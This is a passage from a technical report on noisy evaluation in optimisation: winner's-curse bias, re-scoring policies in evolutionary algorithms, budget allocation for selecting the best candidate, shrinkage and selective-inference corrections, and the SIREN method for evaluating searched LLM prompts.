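| DD | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

In a very long game, the share of rounds spent in each state settles to a list v that one more round leaves unchanged, so vM = v, with the four shares adding to 1. Here v is 94.3 per cent CC, 2.8 per cent each for CD and DC, and 0.1 per cent DD. Player 1's exact payoff is

3·v_CC + 0·v_CD + 5·v_DC + 1·v_DD = 2.97 points a round.

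Plain tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. If it plays a copy of itself and slips 1 per cent of the time, one slip starts a run of retaliation that only another slip can end. In the long run the four states become equally common, and it earns 2.25, the same as the coin tossers.

Many experiments use short games, though, and the long-run figure can be badly wrong for them. For a game that ends, *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) computes the probabilities of the four states in each round and adds up the expected payoffs. The opening moves give the probabilities for round one, and multiplying by M gives those for each following round. Over ten rounds that open with mutual cooperation, the slipping tit-for-tat players earn 2.95 a round, compared with 2.25 in the long run, because most pairs haven't had time to stop cooperating. Both figures are exact. The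 forgiving players earn 2.98 over ten rounds and 2.97 in the long run, so the length of the game hardly affects their payoff.

Opening moves can permanently affect payoffs if the strategies never act at random. Two tit-for-tat players without slips earn 3 each if both open with cooperation and 1 each if both open with defection. If only one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each. Akin's *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows more generally that the long-run payoff doesn't depend on the opening moves if the Markov chain of play has a single set of states that it eventually enters and never leaves. If there is more than one such set, the payoff depends on where play begins. Nowak avoids the problem by keeping every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, usually by one in ten thousand.

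The method needs more computation as memory grows, because a pair of strategies that remember n rounds needs 4ⁿ states. That means 16 states for two rounds and over a million for ten.

An individual's fitness can be noisy even when the payoff for each pair is exact. In Nowak's simulations each player picks random partners, usually just one, and may also be picked by others, so its total payoff depends on whom it met and how often it played. An earlier model by Tkadlec and colleagues removed this noise by having everyone play everyone. According to Nowak, this limited that model to populations of 100 or 200, while the random-partner version ran with up to 100,000.

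### Noise-free test functions

Researchers who test optimisers on artificial problems can get exact values with less computation, because they add the noise themselves. The optimiser receives only noisy scores, and the researcher looks up the noise-free value of whatever it returns. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) scores optimisers this way. Halim, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, point out that the true function usually isn't available in real problems and has to be inferred from samples.

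The result depends on which solution the researcher looks up. *Black-Box Optimization Revisited* (2020) requires each optimiser to recommend a solution, separately from the ones it asks to have evaluated, and scores the recommendation. The paper calls this separation critical when there is noise. In the population of 100 with single evaluations, looking up the best true fitness among all the individuals visited would give the search a score of 5.0, but the individual it would return has a true fitness of 2.2.

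The noise-free value also isn't always the expected score. Hansen, Finck and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009*, define a widely used set of noisy test functions, some of which multiply the true value by a random factor. In the severe version of their Gaussian noise, that factor averages 1.65, so the mean score is 65 per cent above the noise-free value. For another type of noise, they draw outliers from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. They designed the noise so that any reasonable way of summarising the scores puts solutions in the same order, so the noise-free value is safe for ranking.

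Hansen and colleagues also object to expected value as a measure of performance, because most evolutionary algorithms don't optimise it. Suppose one candidate always scores 1 and another scores 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the expected score but loses nine out of ten single comparisons, so an algorithm that ranks by single scores will often discard it. The objection is fair as a description of what the algorithm does, but the expected score is still the right number to report for someone who will use the result many times and collect the total.

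### Repeatable scores on a fixed panel

Giving every candidate the same fixed panel of random seeds, test problems or opponents removes visible noise with less computation. This makes scores repeatable, but it cancels only the luck that all candidates share. Each score still contains an error that depends on how well the panel happens to suit that candidate, and the search picks a candidate with a favourable error.

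Suppose the 50 equal game strategies from the start of the report all play the same ten seeded games, and different seeds favour different strategies. The best record is still about 8.4 wins. Replaying those ten games always gives the same record, which can look like confirmation, but the same strategy would win about five of ten games with new seeds.

Whether a fixed panel gives an exact score depends on what the score is meant to represent. A deterministic test on twelve machines has no sampling error if the factory has only those twelve and wants a schedule for them, but it has a lot if the twelve are a sample from thousands. Exact payoffs against a fixed set of opponents have the same limitation. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, complain that results for this game typically rest on a small and somewhat arbitrary set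 of opponents. They ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across all the settings.

The standard demonstration of selection on a fixed panel comes from machine learning. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied two-class classifiers, which have a few settings to tune. The usual method is to try many settings and keep those with the lowest error on held-out data. They drew 1,000 small data sets from an artificial problem with unlimited data and tuned a classifier on each one. The error used for tuning kept falling throughout the tuning. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of each sample.

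They saw the same thing on real data when they compared two versions of a classifier on 13 data sets, one with a single scale for all the input features and the other with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it should never do worse, but it did worse on most of the data sets. On the heart-disease data it had a better tuning score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a worse test error (22.8 per cent against 16.7).

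Cawley and Talbot then measured how much a common shortcut underestimates the error. A researcher tunes the settings once on all the data, then repeatedly splits the same data into training and test parts to estimate the error. The settings therefore depend partly on the test data. On all 13 data sets, the shortcut gave a lower error than tuning afresh inside each split. The difference was 1.2 percentage points on the breast cancer data, where the three classifiers in the paper differed by only 0.2 points under an unbiased protocol.

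The bias differs between methods, so it can distort comparisons. Another popular protocol tuned the settings on the first five splits of each data set and used the median settings for all 100. It lowered the reported heart-disease error by 1.0 point for one classifier and 0.3 for another. When one classifier was evaluated with this protocol and the other two with the unbiased one, it looked significantly better than both, although the unbiased results showed no significant difference among the three. The protocol also lowered the error most for the classifier with the noisiest tuning, whose problems most needed to be detected.

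Tuning on a fixed panel can leave someone with a worse result as well as an inflated score. To see how often this happens, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs that had recorded both the tuning error and the error on separate test data. They excluded the 38.5 per cent of runs that never found a noticeable improvement on the starting settings. In about 60 per cent of the remaining runs, the final choice was as good on the test data as any earlier choice in the run. In about 10 per cent, it was worse than the starting settings. Larger data sets and repeated splits made this less common.

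Giving every candidate a different panel sometimes helps. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared one fixed split of the data with a new random split for each candidate. If a fixed split raises or lowers all scores together, it leaves the ranking almost intact, and reshuffling only adds noise. If the fixed split happens to favour a whole region of mediocre settings, reshuffling helps protect against choosing one of them. In their simulations, reshuffling helped when the candidates were close in quality and their errors were only weakly related, and hurt when good settings stood out clearly.

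Schneider and colleagues re-examined reshuffling in the case where it helps most, a single held-out set with one particular accuracy measure. Reshuffling improved the chosen settings' test score by about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it widened the gap between their tuning and test scores by about 0.055. Using a new panel for each candidate can therefore produce a better winner with a more inflated score. The winner still needs a retest on data from outside the original pool, because all the splits come from that pool.

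### Switching off a policy's random actions

When an individual chooses its actions at random according to probabilities, testers often remove this noise by making it always take its most probable action. This makes the score less variable, but the policy being tested may differ from the original one.

The forgiving player above cooperates one third of the time after a defection. Its most probable response to a defection is to defect, so switching off its randomness turns it into plain tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat opponent that makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the original earns 2.92 points a round in the long run, and the switched-off version earns 2.25. Switching off the randomness can also raise the score. A player that cooperates slightly less than half the time earns just over 2.25 against a coin tosser, but its switched-off version always defects and earns 3.

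Removing the randomness before the search has a different effect, because it changes what evolution can find. Nowak ran the same evolutionary process with strategies that could cooperate with any probability and with strategies that had to be almost certain to cooperate or almost certain to defect in each situation. With one round of memory, large populations and frequent mutation, the unrestricted strategies reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried, while the 16 restricted strategies reached it in none. With two rounds of memory, there are 65,536 restricted strategies, and they did as well as the unrestricted ones.

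Someone who intends to use the policy with its randomness switched off can treat that version as a separate individual with its own true fitness. Fresh evaluations of it give an unbiased estimate of that fitness, but not of the fitness of the random policy that the search selected. If the random policy will be used, the test has to let it act at random and average over the results.

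## How should a limited number of evaluations be spent on finding the best individual?

Each fresh evaluation of the winner leaves one fewer for finding a better individual. During a run, evaluations determine which individuals become parents. Afterwards, they help choose which individual to return and provide an estimate of its fitness for the report.

Steering the search tolerates noise best because it consists of many small decisions, and if bad luck eliminates a good individual, variation may produce a similar one later. The choice at the end happens only once, so it should be based on more accurate scores. It can reuse scores from the search, because an old score is still evidence about which finalist is better, even if luck has inflated it. The final estimate of the chosen individual's fitness needs fresh evaluations that were not used in the search or the choice.

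### Lucky survivors

An elitist algorithm keeps an individual until another scores higher. If it never re-scores the individuals it keeps, one lucky evaluation can keep a mediocre individual in the population for a long time. Suppose a parent's only score was 3σ above its true fitness. An offspring that is truly better by σ then needs an error of at least +2σ to replace it, which happens about once in 44 evaluations.

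Schmitt and colleagues guarded against overrated settings when they calibrated SimpopLocal, their model of town growth. The search made about five million evaluations, or almost 500 million simulations, and used 1 per cent of the evaluations to re-score settings it had already evaluated. They reasoned that an overrated setting would probably get a realistic score the second time and drop out. They didn't repeat the calibration without re-scoring, so it isn't clear how much it helped.

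OpenMOLE, the software platform that ran the calibration, now re-scores much more often. Its documentation page *Stochasticity Management* explains that underrated individuals do little harm because the algorithm can try a very similar one later, but overrated individuals stay in the population and produce offspring. The platform therefore evaluates each new individual once and spends a fixed share of all evaluations, 20 per cent in its example, on re-scoring members of the current population. An individual's fitness is then, for instance, the median of its scores so far, and the individuals that survive longest become the best measured. According to OpenMOLE, re-scoring isn't enough, because newcomers with one or two lucky scores still tend to replace well-tested individuals. The algorithm therefore also treats a high number of evaluations as an objective, alongside good fitness.

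### Why ignoring the noise can help the search

Arnold and Beyer theoretically analysed an algorithm that keeps one parent and creates one offspring at a time, on a smooth test function with normally distributed noise. The algorithm gained more true fitness per generation when it never re-scored its parent than when it did so every generation, even though overrated parents caused long periods of stagnation. Without re-scoring, it also needed only one evaluation per generation instead of two, and it didn't drift towards worse solutions when the noise was strong. One drawback was that a common rule for setting the size of mutations stopped working. The rule relies on how often offspring succeed, and offspring of an overrated parent rarely succeed, however well chosen the mutations are.

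Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, prove a much larger difference for a simple algorithm on a standard test problem. The algorithm, the (1+1) EA, also keeps one parent, and an offspring replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. In the problem, LeadingOnes, the goal is a string of n ones, and a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero. In the simplest noise model, each evaluation has probability q of scoring the string as if one random bit were flipped.

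If the algorithm re-scores its parent in every iteration, earlier work shows that it remains efficient only if q is at most of the order of (log n)/n². For n = 100 that is about 0.0005, leaving aside a constant factor. Above that level the running time grows faster than any power of n. If the algorithm instead keeps the parent's first score, and mutation flips one random bit at a time, Antipov and Doerr show that it finds the solution and scores it correctly within an expected

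(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

iterations. Even if half of all evaluations are wrong, this is only about 6n², or 60,000 iterations for n = 100. The same formula gives n² without noise. In their experiments, too, the version without re-scoring performed much as it did without noise, while the other version struggled even on small problems.

For example, suppose n = 100 and the parent begins with 50 ones and has a correct score of 50. Mutation changes bit 25 to a zero, but the noise flips it back during the evaluation. The offspring therefore scores 50 and replaces the parent, although its true score is only 24.

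- If the algorithm keeps the score of 50, it rejects almost every later offspring, because nearly all of them still have the zero at position 25. The search stands still, but bits 26 to 50 stay intact. Once mutation repairs bit 25, which takes about 100 iterations, the true score returns to 50.
- If the algorithm re-scores the parent, it finds the true value of 24 and accepts any offspring that scores 24 or more. A zero anywhere in bits 26 to 50 no longer affects the score, so the algorithm accepts those changes as ties. In the 100 iterations that it typically takes to repair bit 25, mutation flips bits in that stretch about 25 times, and most of the earlier progress is lost.

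Re-scoring also creates more opportunities for error. A good parent can lose its place because of one unlucky new score, which can't happen if the algorithm keeps the old score.

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) had already shown, in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, that re-scoring also greatly reduces the noise that the (1+1) EA can tolerate on OneMax, where the score is the number of ones. They also studied a version that re-scores but accepts an offspring only if it beats the parent by some margin. With a margin of 1, the algorithm tolerated noise in at least 18 per cent of evaluations, and with a margin of 2, in nearly all of them. This suggests that an old lucky score helps by acting as a margin, because an offspring must then be clearly better to be accepted.

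The benefit of not re-scoring the parent has limits. On LeadingOnes, a few mutations can produce an individual whose true fitness matches the parent's falsely high score, and the proof for noise that can flip several bits requires the noise to flip fewer bits than mutation does. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, and late in a search most mutations change fitness only slightly, so it may take very long to find an individual whose true fitness matches the parent's lucky score. Antipov and Doerr also cite an ant-colony algorithm, which builds solutions by imitating the trails of ants, that essentially fails on shortest-path problems with random distances unless it re-scores its solutions. Occasional re-scoring, as in SimpopLocal, falls between the two policies in these proofs, so the proofs are not evidence against it.

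All these theorems are about how quickly the search reaches good solutions, not how accurate the stored score is. In the example with 100 bits, an algorithm that stopped before repairing bit 25 would report a score of 50 for a string whose true fitness is 24. Re-scoring the parent doesn't give an unbiased estimate either, because its survival in each comparison depends partly on its latest score.

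Another way to cope with noise is to spend evaluations on a larger population. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) simulated an algorithm that keeps μ individuals, at several noise levels. With strong noise and a small μ, it progressed several orders of magnitude more slowly than without noise. The gap closed quickly as μ grew, and the best μ increased with the noise level.

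Hong and Nelson (2009), in *A Brief Introduction to Optimization via Simulation*, advise increasing the number of evaluations per individual during the search. Early on, bad individuals compete with much better ones, so a few evaluations can separate them, but many more are needed as the differences shrink. If the software only allows a fixed number per individual, they suggest first testing a few very different solutions to find how many evaluations it takes to tell the apparent best from the apparent worst, then using at least that many in the search.

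### Four ways to choose the winner

When the search ends, many individuals may have similar scores. *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments* (Jaśkowski and Kotłowski, 2008) compared four ways of dividing a fixed number of evaluations among these individuals.

**Equal sampling** evaluates every individual the same number of times and picks the one with the highest average. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski call this the naive procedure and say it is the usual practice. It is the right design for measuring every individual's fitness, but for finding the best one it uses most of the budget on individuals that have no chance of being picked.

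**The halving tournament** gives each individual a few evaluations, drops the worse half, gives the survivors the same number again, and repeats until one is left. Each individual's average includes its scores from earlier rounds. With 64 individuals and 8,192 evaluations, equal sampling gives each individual 128. The tournament gives each remaining individual 64 per round, so the half dropped after the first round get only 64, and the two finalists get 384 each.

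**Candidate selection** decides after every single evaluation which individual to test next. It starts with one evaluation each. Then it computes for each individual

(its average − its rival's average)² × its number of evaluations,

and tests the individual for which this is smallest. The rival is the current leader, or the runner-up if the individual is itself the leader. A small value means that the comparison is still uncertain, because the averages are close or the individual has had few tests. Suppose A averages 5.0 after four evaluations, B averages 4.5 after nine, and C averages 3.0 after one. The values are 1.0 for A, 2.25 for B and 4.0 for C, so A gets the next evaluation.

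**The Bayesian one-step rule** also picks one individual at a time, but it uses the mean μ and spread s of true fitness in the population as well as the noise σ. It first shrinks each average towards the population mean according to its reliability, as in the normal model, so averages of only a few scores shrink most. It then calculates how much one more evaluation of each individual would raise the expected fitness of the final choice, and evaluates the one with the largest gain. An evaluation that can't change the choice has zero gain. Nobody knows μ, s and σ exactly in practice, so Jaśkowski and Kotłowski used the rule as a benchmark. It is the best rule that looks one evaluation ahead, but they don't know whether it is the best overall.

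### How the four procedures performed

In each test, Jaśkowski and Kotłowski drew the true fitness of between 2 and 4,096 individuals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They added normal noise with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 64, and allowed 8,192 evaluations in total. They repeated each test 1,000 times and recorded the average true fitness of the chosen individual. This measure hardly penalises a procedure for picking the worse of two nearly equal individuals.

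With little noise and many evaluations per individual, all four procedures did about equally well. Equal sampling fell behind once the noise was as large as the population spread and each individual got fewer than 32 evaluations. At a noise level of 8, with 32 evaluations per individual, it returned an individual with little more than half the best available fitness. Candidate selection did at least as well as the tournament in almost every test, and in most tests it came close to the Bayesian rule without using any of that rule's inputs. At the highest noise level, no procedure could reliably pick the better of two individuals even with 4,096 evaluations each, because the noise in each average was still as large as the population spread. At that level of noise, the choice is right only three times in four.

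They also worked out how many times more evaluations equal sampling would need to match candidate selection.

| Noise relative to population spread | 32 individuals | 512 individuals | 4,096 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 36.4 | 171 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 6.0 |

The factor of 171 corresponds to only a small loss in fitness. Under the normal model, equal sampling with noise of 0.5 and two evaluations per individual already returns an individual with a fitness of 3.4, while the best of the 4,096 has about 3.6. The factor is large because closing such a small gap takes a great many evaluations. The factor of 11.5 in the row below matters far more, because equal sampling there returns an individual with a fitness of about 1.2, and the factor implies that candidate selection returns one with about 2.8.

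More candidates can also make the result worse. With noise of 8, candidate selection did best with 512 individuals and clearly worse with 1,024, although the best of 1,024 is fitter on average. It used too many of its evaluations on initial tests of every individual, so discarding half of them at random before any testing would have improved the result. Under the normal model, equal sampling peaks earlier at this noise level, with a fitness of 1.9 at about 64 individuals, and falls to 0.6 with 4,096. Only the Bayesian rule did not get worse as candidates were added, because it uses σ and s to determine that leaving most individuals untested is better.

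These experiments used normal noise with the same σ for every individual, which favours simple averages. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski left tests with heavy-tailed noise and real data for later. Candidate selection could do badly if σ varies, because its formula treats all scores as equally noisy. It also needs each result before it can choose the next test, which is inconvenient for anyone who runs hundreds of evaluations in parallel. The tournament needs only six rounds for 64 individuals, and all evaluations within a round can run at once.

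### Ranking and selection, and best-arm identification

Other fields have studied the same choice for decades. In simulation research it is called ranking and selection, and much of that work aims for a guarantee. The user names the smallest difference δ that matters in practice, and the procedure promises to find the best individual with a probability of, for example, 95 per cent whenever it leads the others by at least δ. Hong and Nelson describe Bechhofer's procedure from 1954, which gives every individual

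2h²σ²/δ²

evaluations, rounded up, where h depends on the number of individuals and the required probability. For 100 individuals with σ = 4, δ = 1 and a probability of 95 per cent, h is about 3.0. Each individual then needs roughly 300 evaluations, or 30,000 altogether. The number is so high because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all the others are exactly δ behind the best.

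Later procedures save evaluations by dropping individuals as soon as they are clearly behind. Bayesian procedures, like Jaśkowski and Kotłowski's benchmark, use each evaluation where it should most improve the choice. Hong and Nelson cite a comparison by Branke, Chick and Schmidt over thousands of test problems, in which no procedure was best on all of them. The Bayesian procedures often needed the fewest evaluations, but they don't offer the same kind of guarantee.

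In machine learning this problem is called best-arm identification, after a gambler who tries several slot machines ("arms") to find the one that pays best. One version fixes the probability of a correct choice and minimises the number of pulls, as Bechhofer's approach does. The other, which Jaśkowski and Kotłowski studied, fixes the number of pulls and seeks the best possible choice. In both versions, only the quality of the machine chosen at the end counts, not the gambler's winnings along the way.

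Successive halving, a standard method for a fixed budget, resembles the halving tournament but usually gives each round the same total number of evaluations. With 64 individuals and 8,192 evaluations, each individual gets about 21 in the first round, and the last two get about 680 each in the final round. The tournament spends half its budget on the first round. Successive halving is therefore better at separating close finalists but more likely to lose the best individual early.

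After any noisy search, Hong and Nelson recommend running a second set of experiments on the top 5 to 10 per cent of the solutions tried. They call this "cleaning up", a term from Boesel, Nelson and Kim's *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* (2003). It guards against two errors. The search may have tried the best solution but not selected it, and the estimated value of the solution it selected may be badly wrong.

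In *Industrial Strength COMPASS*, Xu, Nelson and Hong built the clean-up into an optimiser. A genetic algorithm first looks for promising regions, and a local search then finds the best solution in each one. The last phase uses the existing scores to drop clearly worse solutions, tests the rest until it identifies the best with the required confidence, and reports that solution's value with a margin of error. They prove that, for normally distributed scores, the margin holds with at least the stated confidence. But the reported value pools all the solution's scores, including those used to select it, so it can still be somewhat too favourable on average.

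### Splitting 1,000 evaluations

Suppose a search has ended with 100 individuals, with s = 2 and σ = 4 as before, and there are 1,000 evaluations left for choosing one and estimating its fitness. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the scores from the search. The best of the 100 has an average true fitness of 5.0. With equal sampling, the normal model gives these results:

| Evaluations for choosing | Evaluations for the final estimate | True fitness of the chosen individual | Standard error of the final estimate |
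|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.24 | no fresh estimate |
| 990 | 10 | 4.23 | 1.3 |
| 900 | 100 | 4.17 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.74 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 900 | 2.24 | 0.1 |

If all 1,000 evaluations go into choosing, the only available estimate is the average that made the individual win, which is about 5.9 for an individual whose true fitness is 4.2. Holding back 100 evaluations to measure the winner lowers the true fitness of the chosen individual by only 0.07 points and gives an unbiased estimate that is usually within 0.8 of the truth. Holding back ten instead of 100 hardly improves the choice, and the estimate is then often off by more than a point. Using 100 evaluations to choose and 900 to measure gives a very precise estimate, but the chosen individual is only about half as good as it could have been.

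The 900 evaluations for choosing work better when split into two stages. The first stage gives each of the 100 individuals three evaluations, and the second gives each of the top 20 another 30. The individual with the highest average over all 33 scores then has a true fitness of about 4.6. (Keeping ten finalists and giving them 60 each works about equally well.) Equal sampling would need more than 2,000 evaluations to do as well. However, the winner's average over its 33 scores is still too high by nearly 0.6, so the last 100 evaluations are still needed.

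The number of evaluations needed for the final estimate doesn't depend on how many individuals were compared. A standard error of 0.4 takes 100 evaluations here, whether the best individual was chosen from ten or ten thousand. A practical approach is therefore to decide first how precise the reported figure must be, set aside the evaluations needed for that precision, and use the rest to search for and choose the best individual.

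The search's share of the rest is harder to decide, because it depends on how fast the search is still improving. In one example, SimpopLocal, the final retest of the proposed settings took two million simulations, about 0.4 per cent of the number used in the search, but eliminated more than two thirds of the settings.

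## Can statistics correct the bias when fresh evaluations are scarce?

Even after a search has used its whole budget, the scores it has collected can be used to correct the winner's score, because they show how much individuals really differ and how much of a typical lead is luck.

### Shrinking scores towards the mean

Shrinkage replaces every recorded score with

population mean + s²/(s² + σ²) × (recorded score − population mean).

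This is the expected true fitness from the normal model. In the earlier population of 100 (mean 0, s = 2, σ = 4), the factor is 0.2, which reduces the winner's average score from 11.2 to 2.2.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction and call it "disciplined skepticism". It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how true fitness varies before anyone sees the scores. The scores then turn the prior into a posterior mean for each individual, and the decision maker picks the highest one. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero, for a simple reason:

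1. Given all the scores D, the posterior mean of individual i is E[f_i | D], its expected true fitness.
2. D also determines which individual w has the highest posterior mean, so w's posterior mean is E[f_w | D].
3. Averaged over all possible D, the winner's posterior mean therefore equals its true fitness.

The proof for fresh evaluations was similar, but it held for any particular individual. This proof averages over individuals drawn from the prior, so scores can be too high for some individuals and too low for others, as long as the errors cancel. For example, an individual with a true fitness of 8 would get a shrunken score of only 1.6 on average.

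*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with online experiments at Meta. If a company tests many product changes and launches those that pass some test, a good prior is enough to correct their estimated effects. If it tests one change many times and looks only at the tests that passed, the analysis must also model the selection.

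Shrinkage preserves the ranking when every score is equally noisy, but it can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a newcomer in the same population scores 10 in its only evaluation, while a survivor averages 4 over 16 evaluations. The shrinkage factor is 0.2 for the newcomer and 0.8 for the survivor, so their scores shrink to 2.0 and 3.2, making the survivor the better choice.

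### Estimating s and σ from the scores

Nobody knows s and σ in advance, but repeated evaluations reveal both. Using the scores themselves to estimate the prior is called empirical Bayes. With m evaluations of each individual, the calculation is:

1. Compute the variance of each individual's scores around its own average. The mean of these variances estimates σ².
2. Compute the variance of the individuals' averages. This estimates s² + σ²/m.
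3. Subtract σ²/m to get s².

In the example, with four evaluations per individual, the first variance would be about 16 and the second about 8. That gives s² = 8 − 4 = 4 and a shrinkage factor of one half, which reduces the winner's average from 7.1 to 3.5.

With only one evaluation each, the scores have a variance of 20, but we can't tell how much of it is noise, so the winner's lead could be all luck or all real. Win rates are an exception, because the number of games determines the noise. Two evaluations each are enough in principle, but the estimate of s² is poor unless there are many individuals. With ten individuals, the estimate is zero or below in more than a quarter of searches, which would mean shrinking every score all the way to the mean.

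A wrong s gives a wrong correction. If someone assumes s is 4 when it is really 2, the winner's 11.2 shrinks only to 5.6. If they assume s is 1, the 11.2 shrinks to 0.7. The zero-disappointment result still holds within each of these mistaken models, so it can't be used to detect the error.

The shape of the prior also matters. A normal prior fitted the 50 game strategies poorly because five of them were much better than the rest. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) encountered this problem in *Inference on Winners*. In their simulations based on data on economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, the usual normal prior reduced the bias for the top neighbourhoods but didn't eliminate it.

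Mudd and colleagues propose a hybrid shrinkage method to protect against a wrong prior. It multiplies the prior variance by a separate factor for each experiment, which is larger when the estimate is far from the prior mean, so that estimate shrinks by a smaller share. They simulated a wrong prior mean, heavy-tailed true effects, and selection on a second outcome that the analysis ignored. Shrinkage with one common variance did best when its prior was right, but the hybrid performed better when that prior was wrong.

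They then took 167 real experiments that the company had repeated and compared the original estimates with the replications. Compared with the unadjusted estimates, the hybrid reduced average error by 21 per cent and ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12 per cent. However, the unadjusted 90 per cent intervals had 92 per cent coverage, so selection had little visible effect on coverage in this collection.

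### Populations that earlier selection has shaped

Evolutionary searches break the assumptions of empirical Bayes in ways that separate experiments do not, for example when data from different generations are pooled. Suppose the log of a run contains 100 early individuals with an average true fitness of −20 and the current 100 with an average of 0. Pooling them gives a mean of −10 and a very large s, which raises the shrinkage factor to 0.87. The current winner's score of 11.2 then shrinks only to 8.4, instead of 2.2.

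Analysing only the survivors causes a different error. If the algorithm keeps the best 50 of the 100 with their old scores, those scores average 3.6, but the survivors' true fitness averages 0.7. The survivors' scores vary less than noise alone would produce without selection, so the estimate of s² is zero and every survivor gets a corrected score of 3.6. Keeping the discarded individuals' scores avoids this, because the prior has to describe the population before selection.

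A fixed test set is harder to deal with. If evaluation is deterministic, σ appears to be zero and the method shrinks nothing. Treating the test items as the repeats fixes this for individuals that were not selected on those items. But after many generations of selection on the same 25 problems, the whole population may suit those problems unusually well. Its mean is then too high, and comparing its members can't reveal an error they all share.

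### Why the ordinary interval covers too rarely

The ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is the recorded score plus or minus 1.96σ. For an individual named in advance, the error exceeds +1.96σ, putting the whole interval above the true fitness, only 2.5 per cent of the time. This happens much more often for the winner. If n individuals are equally good, the chance that none of them has such a large error is 0.975ⁿ, so the interval covers the winner's true fitness 78 per cent of the time with ten individuals and 28 per cent with fifty. With two it still covers 95 per cent, because the interval almost never lies entirely below the winner's true fitness. In the example with 100 individuals of differing fitness, it covers the winner's true fitness about one time in three.

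Andrews and colleagues correct the interval without a prior. In the simplest case, with independent normal scores and a known σ, their method uses only the winner's and runner-up's scores. The winner's score must be at least as high as the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. For any assumed true fitness, this distribution gives the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed.

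- The point estimate is the true fitness at which this probability is one half. It is too high half the time and too low half the time.
- The ends of the 95 per cent interval are the values at which the probability is 2.5 and 97.5 per cent.

In the example, a typical winner scores 11.2 and a typical runner-up 9.6. The estimate is then 5.4, with an interval from −26 to 18. The interval is so wide because a narrow win is compatible with a very low true fitness. Even a poor individual that beat 9.6 would probably beat it only slightly. If the runner-up had scored 0, the interval would run from 2.9 to 19.0, almost the same as the ordinary interval of 3.4 to 19.0.

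This interval is conditional, meaning that it covers each individual's true fitness in 95 per cent of the cases in which that individual wins. When the race is close, requiring only 95 per cent coverage averaged over all possible winners can give shorter intervals. The simplest way to do this is to widen every individual's interval until all of them hold at once. With 100 individuals that means ±3.5σ, even when one individual is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which starts from such a wide interval and applies the truncation argument within it. In their simulations the hybrid was usually shorter than both other intervals, but it can fail badly in the rare cases where a clearly inferior individual wins.

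These corrections may or may not change a conclusion. In data from an experiment on charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the lower end of its ordinary confidence interval. In JOBSTART, a job-training experiment, the San Jose programme had far better results than the others. According to MIT's *How to avoid a "winner's curse" for social programs*, the corrections indicated that its lead was probably not due to chance alone.

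Newer methods try to shorten the intervals. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) widens the interval only enough to account for likely winners, rather than every individual. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), Bakshi, Gao and colleagues add some randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods and choices nearly as good as taking the top scorers. They apply the method to several problems, including leaderboards of models.

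All of this assumes a fixed set of candidates, but in an evolutionary run, earlier scores also determine which candidates exist. The simple truncation argument doesn't account for that.

### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for searches over prompts and language-model programs. SIREN avoids modelling the search by starting only after it has ended.

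1. **Freeze a shortlist.** The search keeps a small set of candidates, and nobody may add or change any after this point.
2. **Score a separate pool.** Every candidate answers a pool of test items that the search never used.
3. **Split the pool at random.** In the main experiments, half of the items are for selection and half for measurement.
4. **Select on the first half.** SIREN gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/temperature), where scores run from 0 to 1. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the top scorer, and a high one spreads it out.
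5. **Measure on the second half.** The result of the split is the weighted average of the candidates' scores on these items.
6. **Repeat and average.** The main experiments used ten splits.
7. **Bootstrap over items.** SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the final average, both directly as a measurement item and indirectly by changing the weights as a selection item. It then gives the items random weights 2,000 times, and the spread of the results determines the confidence interval. This doesn't require running the search again.

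The final number estimates the expected score on new items of a candidate drawn at random from the shortlist with these weights. How close this is to the winner's true fitness depends on the temperature. The main experiments set it to 1, which makes the weights almost equal, so SIREN measures something close to the average quality of the shortlist. For example, if nine prompts score 30 per cent and one scores 40, the best prompt gets 11 per cent of the weight, and the expected score is 31 per cent.

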